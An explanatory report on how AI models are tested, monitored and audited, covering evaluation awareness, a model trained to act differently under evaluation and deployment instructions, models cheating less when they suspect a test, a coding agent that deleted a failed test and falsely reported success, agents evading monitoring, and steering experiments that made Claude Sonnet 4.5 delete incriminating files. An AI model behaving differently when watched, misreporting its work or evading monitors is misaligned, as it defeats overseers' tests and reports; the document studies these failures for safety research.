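Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its standing instructions described an evaluation and another when they described deployment. On new prompts with the same instructions as in training, it gave the intended label every time. He then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. In 2,880 cases, the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time and no valid label two thirds of the time. It gave the evaluation label in 32% of the reworded evaluation cases and 35% of the reworded deployment cases, so it was no longer telling the two apart.

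This demonstration shows that a real language model can have two policies, and that testing it only under evaluation instructions will reveal only one of them. Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained the model to switch between them, so the result is not evidence that models develop such a switch on their own. The switch also depended on exact wording, so the result does not show that a model can recognise an unannounced test. The outputs were labels, so the experiment involved no harmful behaviour. A single test under the deployment instructions would have exposed the second policy.

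Santos-Grueiro's framework also gives a more hopeful result, a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. The frequency of any behaviour can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between everything the model observes and whether it is in a test or in real use, with the two equally likely. If the model's only clue is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 nats and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the clue is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 99 points, which rules out almost nothing. Testers can therefore reduce how misleading the results can be by making tests harder to tell from real use, even if they know nothing about the model's inner workings.

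### How often models suspect a test

Current models often recognise that they are, or may be, under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It is easiest to measure when a model mentions the possibility in its reasoning text. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that this happened at rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for a later experimental model. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour.

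The rates are now much higher in some tests. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test AISI ran before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure isn't directly comparable with Hobbhahn's because the tests were different. A model can also consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that considered it in nearly every task, including real ones, would not be very good at telling tests from real use.

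How often a model says it suspects a test can also understate its ability to recognise one. Souly and colleagues found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to bring up testing unprompted, but both models could distinguish tests from real use. A developer who relied only on reasoning text might have concluded that evaluation awareness affected the newer model's results less.

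Anthropic therefore also looks in a model's internal activity for awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked this awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. This is closer to what an overseer needs to know than a count of remarks in which a model suspects a test. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Awareness might make a model more careful in one test and more reckless in another, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish these effects.

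### Whether suspicion changes what models do

OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural alignment tests. The usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test, and so look safer than they are. Hobbhahn reported evidence for this, finding that making a model less aware of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, while making it more aware reduced that behaviour.

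peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a similar effect in Claude Fable 5.2, the more widely available version of Mythos 5.2. The model worked on a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one added line in one environment.

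Safety tests can also make AI agents look less safe than they are in real use. In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable decisions in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was for.

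Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's objective raised or lowered the rate substantially, depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A model told that a test measures persistence, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

This may help explain peralice's result. The line added to Fable's prompt announced a test and also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, a strong hint about the objective. The models and tasks differed too, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that an overseer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour.

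The size of the effect matters most when a developer compares versions. In the invented figures below, a model misbehaves less often when it suspects a test, and the overall rate of misbehaviour falls from 10% in one version to 6% in the next.

| | Tests in which the model suspects a test | Misbehaviour when it suspects | Misbehaviour when it doesn't | Overall rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
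| Old version | 50% | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| New version, if it behaves better | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| New version, if it is only more suspicious | 75% | 2% | 18% | 6% |

If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its rate of misbehaviour there falls from about 18% to about 10% in one case and stays at 18% in the other. The developer should keep the new training method in the first case and look for another in the second. Splitting the results by whether the model voiced suspicion would help only partly, because models don't voice every suspicion and the tests that make them suspicious may also offer the most tempting opportunities to misbehave. An experiment that changes what the model knows while keeping the task the same, as Hsu and Arnesen's did, gives much better evidence.

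### Tests that led to action

Despite these problems, test results change developers' decisions. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. By contrast, OpenAI had no test for the fault in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

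A developer can shelve a model, just as it can roll back an update, without diagnosing the fault. The question being tested was therefore fairly easy. None of the theorems above is a reason to ignore a bad result, because Srivastava's bound concerns faults that tests miss and Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns models that pass.

A bad test result can still be a false alarm, as Hsu and Arnesen's findings show. Nobody can directly check the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, because nobody will learn how the model would have behaved in public use. But a developer doesn't need to be certain of a fault to justify a delay. If releasing a faulty model would do ten times as much harm as a delay, delaying is better whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%. Repairing the model is harder than deciding to delay it, because the developer has to find the cause and then confirm that the new version behaves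 better, rather than just scoring better on the same tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Tests can also show which faults need attention in which model. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. It was also significantly more likely to produce outputs that differed misleadingly from its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. AISI cautions that it tested a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have detected that they were being tested. Even so, a difference between models in the same scenarios gives developers something specific to investigate.

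The timing of tests limits what they can prevent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using earlier versions for months. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise during this internal use, and that tests of the final version could not have caught several recent incidents. Apollo Research does this kind of testing and has an interest in getting earlier access, at the level employees have, but its point about timing holds regardless.

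### Making tests more like real use

Both theorems suggest that testers should make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. One way is to build more realistic scenarios, with plausible files, ordinary requests and longer tasks. These bring rare conditions into the tests and give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But it is hard to know when a scenario is realistic enough. If a model stops mentioning that it might be in a test, it may no longer detect the test, or it may detect it without mentioning it, as the comparison of Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 suggests. The most convincing check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, which requires data from real use. OpenAI has begun to directly track this difference.

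Another approach starts from real tasks. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model, which addresses three weaknesses of ordinary tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists these as poor coverage, unrepresentative tests and evaluation awareness. In Srivastava's terms, replaying brings ε close to δ. A condition that arises in 1 of 100,000 real conversations would come up about 13 times in a random sample of 1.3 million, the number OpenAI analysed.

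Replayed conversations represent only past use, however. If a new model is the first that can operate a customer's computer, old conversations will contain few examples of what can go wrong. Customers may also bring it harder or riskier tasks because it is more capable. For these cases, testers still have to imagine situations that haven't happened yet.

OpenAI observes that developers usually can't share real conversations with academics, safety organisations or other independent researchers, because those conversations are private. The most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is therefore often available only to the company that built it. Outside testers can run their own realistic scenarios, but they can't easily check how closely these match what customers do.

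### Watching models after release

Overseers who monitor a system after release observe real use directly, so they do not have to predict it from tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies, and then trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

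Data from real use can show how common a fault is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Around 2% of sessions included severe cases of misrepresenting success, and around 2% included severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent removed a test that it had failed to convert and told its user that the conversion was complete. The agent had mentioned the removal in its reasoning text, so a monitor that read only the final summary would have missed the fault.

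Monitoring also covers far more cases than any test. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and a dangerous condition arises in 1 of every 100,000. The condition will come up about ten times a day, more often than in a year of small test runs. But if the monitor wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless conversations, reviewers will have to go through about 1,000 false alarms a day, or roughly 100 for each real case. To make this manageable, the developer needs a much more accurate monitor, a second automated check, or a rule that sends reviewers only the highest-stakes cases.

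AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work. These techniques may also be getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties of models that make monitoring possible across AISI's pre-release tests. Many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Developers therefore also depend on pre-release tests to judge how far they will be able to rely on monitoring once the model is in use.

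Monitoring and testing work best when each improves the other. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents in which it behaved unsafely. The company built new tests from these failures, worked to improve the model's alignment, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is direct evidence that a behavioural test can guide a repair and help confirm that it worked. These tests had an advantage over most pre-release tests because OpenAI already knew which situations to include. The model had failed in them during internal use, when staff could still pause it.

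## Audits with different degrees of access

OpenAI's staff could turn their model's failures into new tests because they had access to the model, its logs and its training records. An outside auditor, who checks a system against a set of criteria, has only what the developer provides.

### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access that auditors can have. With black-box access, auditors can only give a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them see the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and internal activity, and fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access falls between the two. For example, an auditor might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, but not its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information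 about how the developer built, tested and uses the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results.

Suppose a medical chatbot sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. The invented findings below show what auditors might learn from each kind of access.

| Access | Methods it allows | What an auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test questions, attempts to provoke bad answers | The chatbot gives the wrong dose in 3% of test conversations |
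| White-box | Attacks guided by the model's internals, readings of internal activity, fine-tuning | A little fine-tuning brings back other wrong doses that the chatbot had stopped giving |
| Outside-the-box | Checks of training data, code and methods | A dosage table in the training data has a misplaced decimal point |

White-box access includes black-box access, because anyone who has the model can run it. In Blackwell's terms, black-box results are a garbling of what a white-box auditor has, so an ideal auditor never does worse with the weights than without them. Outside-the-box access can't be ranked against the other two in this way, because an auditor with only the training documents can't run tests, while one with only the weights can't see which document taught the model a wrong dose. Auditors who have the weights should still test the finished product, since the company may have put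 filters around the model.

### What black-box auditors miss

No auditor can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes them unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test questions don't provoke. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

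White-box access can make the search for harmful behavior much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one word in a 20-word request would make a model give harmful advice, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are about 20 × 50,000 = 1 million possible changes. A black-box auditor has to try them one at a time. A white-box auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and use it to estimate the effect of all million changes at once. The estimates are rough, so the auditor still has to test the most promising changes, but only a few hundred of them.

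Black-box auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that blocks the answer. The chatbot's users are equally safe in both cases, but if the company also sells the model to businesses without the filter, those businesses' users are safe only if the model itself refuses.

A system can also pass a test for the wrong reasons. Casper and colleagues note that it may satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Access to the training data helps because an auditor can check whether it contains the test questions.

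Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves, because they could bring out the same abilities.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is somewhat plausible for source code alone, but a language model's behaviour depends far more on its weights and data than on the program that runs it, which is a reason to give auditors access to those too.

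Developers have better grounds to worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights, having them work in secure rooms, and adopting legal safeguards from audits in other industries.

### What black-box audits do well

Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Black-box audits keep the company's algorithms and data private and take fewer resources than other kinds of audit. They also work on any model, so auditors don't need a new procedure each time a developer changes its training methods. Auditors can run them before release or use them to test situations that haven't happened yet.

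Black-box evidence is also easy to attribute to the system itself. If a lending model repeatedly approves men and rejects women whose applications are otherwise identical, it discriminates, whatever its developer intended. A training set with few women is less conclusive evidence, because the developer may have corrected for the imbalance later.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, with a legal presumption as the starting assumption. Suppose a regulator considers a chatbot acceptable if it gives harmful advice in at most 1% of test requests and unacceptable if it does so in 3% or more. The auditor sends 500 requests and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly overturning the presumption. A chatbot presumed acceptable then fails only if it gives 10 or more harmful replies, while one presumed unacceptable passes only if it gives 8 or fewer. A chatbot that gives 9 would therefore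 pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

Auditors can also use the framework to decide when they need more access. They can usually settle a dispute about a system's outputs by sending more requests. But Cen and Alur acknowledge that requests alone can't establish what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They suggest adding other evidence for such questions, but think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary, because a procedure that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one.

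Both papers accept that black-box access isn't always enough, and much of their disagreement comes from the purpose of the audit. Black-box tests suit a regulator deciding whether a product may stay on sale, but they are much less useful to someone working out what to repair. A wrong dose in 3% of conversations is reason enough to suspend the medical chatbot, but finding the misplaced decimal point requires access to the training data.

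### Planting a fault to test an audit

Auditors with more access can use more methods, but they won't necessarily find more faults. A developer can check whether they do by training a known fault into a model and asking auditors to find it.

The developer would have to vary one kind of access at a time to learn which kind helps. Suppose four teams audit the same model. One has only black-box access, another also has the model's internals, a third has the training data instead of the internals, and the fourth has everything. If only the third and fourth teams succeed, the training data probably made the difference. If the developer compared just the first and fourth teams, it couldn't tell whether the data or the internals helped. With only one team at each level of access, it also couldn't rule out that some teams were more skilled.

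Planted faults may be easier to find than unplanned ones. A developer might plant a goal by training the model on documents that teach it, and a team with access to the training data could find those documents with a keyword search. An unplanned fault may not come from any such documents. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 came largely from how rewards were balanced in training, so an auditor who searched the training text for instructions to flatter people might have found nothing.

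Auditors who know that a model has a planted fault know to keep looking. In a real audit, they have to decide when to stop, and they may report a fault that isn't there. The developer can test for this by including some clean models. Suppose a team reports a fault in 9 of 10 faulty models but also in 5 of 10 clean ones. Its success rate on the faulty models is 90%, but its report multiplies the odds of a real fault by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Even if a team finds the right fault, it has not shown that the developer can remove it.

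### METR inside Anthropic

Some outside evaluators now have much more than black-box access. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text.

An evaluator can't learn a company's procedures from a model's weights. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on these procedures as on the model, including whether the company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

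METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can contribute. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

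The review of Anthropic's next report showed how much information a public version can leave out. The public version, from August, described AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research as significant but less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording would also have fitted a speed-up of 1.4, so readers couldn't tell whether the speed-up was close to double or well below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it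 plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators are meant to see this information and share their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can't veto the team's conclusions.

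METR runs on donations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

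OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. The agreements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls pilots, are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's.

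| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
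| Goodfire | Models' internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four scopes at length, and they include plenty of outside-the-box access. METR will be able to examine versions of the model from different points in the training run, along with records of its behaviour and of what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Apollo Research will see training data, test results and records of changes to training. Comparing a model's behaviour before and after a particular change could help it find causes. Mowshowitz thinks that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's findings go straight to the researchers who can fix problems, so they may lead to quick repairs, but it has less of the independence that people expect from an auditor.

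Critics have focused on the limits on evaluators' contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

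These limits could matter a great deal. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, staff were discussing the model's flattery in a Slack channel even though its test scores looked good. An evaluator who saw the scores but not the messages would probably have approved the update too. Evaluators can also learn from staff which records to ask for.

Transluce can request more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI also reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

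### What reaches the public

The scope of an assessment limits what anyone, including the company being assessed, can learn from it. If METR finds no serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, that will be weak evidence about the company's other runs. A good report has to state its scope clearly, or readers may assume the result applies to the whole company.

Redaction affects only readers outside the company and the evaluator. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence about the speed-up of its research, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can act on those conclusions, but can't use the redacted evidence to answer a different question. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important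 evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. In its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR had reported no redactions that were important to its conclusions, apart from any noted in the report. Readers can therefore see that they have to take much more on trust in the later assessment.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable.

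Readers may have weak grounds for relying on evaluators' judgement, however skilled the evaluators are. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to escape people's control. AI evaluators often have to make judgements without the kind of agreed standards that financial auditors use. Cotra thinks that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgements. On this view, redacting evidence weakens a report's credibility and also prevents other researchers from using that evidence to work out better methods.

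Transluce's agreement is stricter and prevents it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so if Transluce found that such a model regularly deceived OpenAI in tests, OpenAI could still correct the fault. But the public and other developers would learn nothing about it from the published results, even though Apollo Research considers internal use a source of some of the most severe risks.

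Another restriction applies to what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though perhaps not whether it was serious.

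Delay is usually less damaging than redaction, because the information comes out eventually. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit once they read about it. It is harder to justify for a fault that users could avoid if they knew about it, such as a tendency to claim that unfinished work is complete. Developers also replace models quickly. If a company replaces a model after 45 days and the report appears after 60, customers will have used the model for all 45 days without knowing about the fault.

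A regulator with the power to demand unredacted reports in confidence could avoid most of these problems. It could examine the evidence behind a conclusion without passing trade secrets to a company's rivals, and see results on internal-only models before their release. It still couldn't learn about anything the evaluators had no access to, so it would also need a say in the scope of the assessment, which OpenAI and the evaluators currently negotiate between themselves. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access than in their pilot, but they haven't finalised the details.

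## Reading a model's internals and repairing what is found

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, studies what happens inside models so that OpenAI can monitor and debug its training. Monitoring depends on reading a model, which means working out what information its internal activity contains. Debugging also requires repairing faults, by changing the model or what happens to its outputs so that the fault stops causing harm. Researchers are so far much better at reading than at repairing.

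### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations, which later layers use. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 activations per word or piece of a word.

To train a probe, researchers need examples with known answers, such as messages from patients who do or don't need urgent care. They run the model on each message, record the activations h at one layer, and find weights w and a constant b that make

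score = σ(w · h + b)

close to 1 for urgent messages and close to 0 for the rest. Here w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ is the S-shaped curve from Epoch AI's index. To read a new message, they calculate its score and treat anything above a threshold, such as 0.5, as urgent. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses a simpler probe to predict whether a program will pass its tests. Its w is the difference between two groups' average activations.

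Researchers often report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen urgent message higher than a randomly chosen routine one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe gives 100%.

A probe finds only what its makers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

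where each d is a fixed direction (a pattern of activations) and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both errors in this approximation and the total of the f values, so most features are at zero for any given piece of text. People or another language model then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "fake or suspicious content". The name is a guess about what the feature represents.

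Neither tool shows what the model does with the information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this point about probes, which show only what someone can decode from the activations. Researchers can test what the model uses by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Steering does this by adding a multiple of a direction v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. A negative α inhibits whatever v represents.

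Accurately reading information from a model's activations doesn't guarantee that changing them will correct its behavior. Suppose, for example, that one activation is 1 in every medical emergency and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it and rely on another activation, which is 1 in only half of emergencies. A probe that reads the first activation is right every time, although the model catches only half of the emergencies. Raising the first activation doesn't change the model's output. Raising the second for every message would make the model catch all the emergencies, but it would also make the model classify every routine message as an emergency.

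### Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it suspected a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used these tools to examine the model's awareness of being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes this as, to the company's knowledge, the first such audit of a leading model before release. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared a version from early in training with the final one. Features for fake or fictional content were among those that strengthened most on tests of misbehaviour, but they barely changed on ordinary documents.

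This reading suggested that the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic tested this by inhibiting 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten were SAE features. Anthropic computed the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

| Test | Voiced suspicion, no steering | Misbehaviour, no steering | Misbehaviour with awareness inhibited |
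|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, inhibiting any of the directions made the model mention testing much less often, but only some of these inhibitions led to misbehaviour. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete files that incriminated it. With one direction inhibited, it did its routine work and then deleted them. Inhibiting ten random features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. Even under the steering that produced the most misbehaviour, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering (about 11% of the time).

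The comparison with random features doesn't rule out every other explanation. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions may have represented ethical conduct as well as awareness of testing, in which case inhibiting them would have directly weakened the model's ethics. Random features would seldom combine the two, so they are a poor check for this problem. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error to get large effects, and left out transcripts that had become garbled.

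Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without any steering. It ran an earlier version of the model 1,000 times. In the runs where the model hadn't voiced suspicion, the features were slightly better than chance at predicting whether it would misbehave. Awareness of testing therefore probably explains a small part of the model's good behaviour, but this evidence doesn't show how small.

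Anthropic deliberately steered the model towards worse behaviour to find out how far to trust the test results, and none of this work repaired the model. The company found fault mainly with the tests and recommended making them more realistic.

### Later checks on Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that inhibiting the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or asking whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this about real requests. The first explanation would call for further training, but the second might call for no change.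 Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

For the same audit, Anthropic used a new tool that turns activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One copy of the model writes a description of a set of activations, and another copy reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which matters because a false description can still help reconstruct the activations.

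Reading a model's internals can also miss awareness that the model expresses in its text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its Mythos Preview model, reports that 6.5% of the model's turns in audit conversations showed signs of awareness only in the internals, 0.8% only in the text, and 0.3% in both. The internal check therefore found many cases that the text didn't reveal, but it clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model had put it into words (0.3% out of 1.1%). If it misses unspoken awareness as often, the true rate of awareness could be much higher.

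A model can also contain information that has little effect on what it does. Anthropic found that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, largely distinguished tests from real use, but that awareness of testing only modestly affected the model's behaviour.

The November check on Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as a link. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was more informative, despite its flaws, because it showed the direction and rough size of the effect on behaviour.

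The direction of this effect may differ between models. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes work by Google DeepMind in which Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. It took more unethical actions when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game. Another problem, raised in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, is that Anthropic's evaluators are largely models from the same family as the model under test. They may agree because they share mistaken assumptions.

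### When the right answer is inside the model

Researchers can test repair more directly by trying to use information inside a model to correct its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this with 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. Doctors invented half the descriptions, and the other half were real messages from patients. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 emergencies, or 45%, while a probe of its activations reached an AUROC of 98.2%.

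Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of changing the activations. They tried one of these on Steerling-8B, a model built around medical concepts that people can adjust. The table gives each method's best setting in their main comparison.

| Method | Emergencies caught before | Caught after | Misses fixed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing medical concepts (Steerling-8B) | 47 of 132 (36%) | 39 (30%) | 17 | 25 |
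| Strengthening SAE features (Qwen) | 65 of 144 (45%) | 65 (45%) | 0 | 0 |
| Shifting activations at one layer (Qwen) | 65 of 144 (45%) | 76 (53%) | 16 | 5 |
| Steering from missed towards caught cases (Qwen) | 65 of 144 (45%) | 80 (56%) | 19 | 4 |

The medical concepts gave no useful control over Steerling-8B. The best setting switched the emergency-related concepts off rather than on, and switching off random concepts did about as well. The SAE intervention had no effect. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change, but the intervention may have been too weak, since even doubling its strength made no difference.

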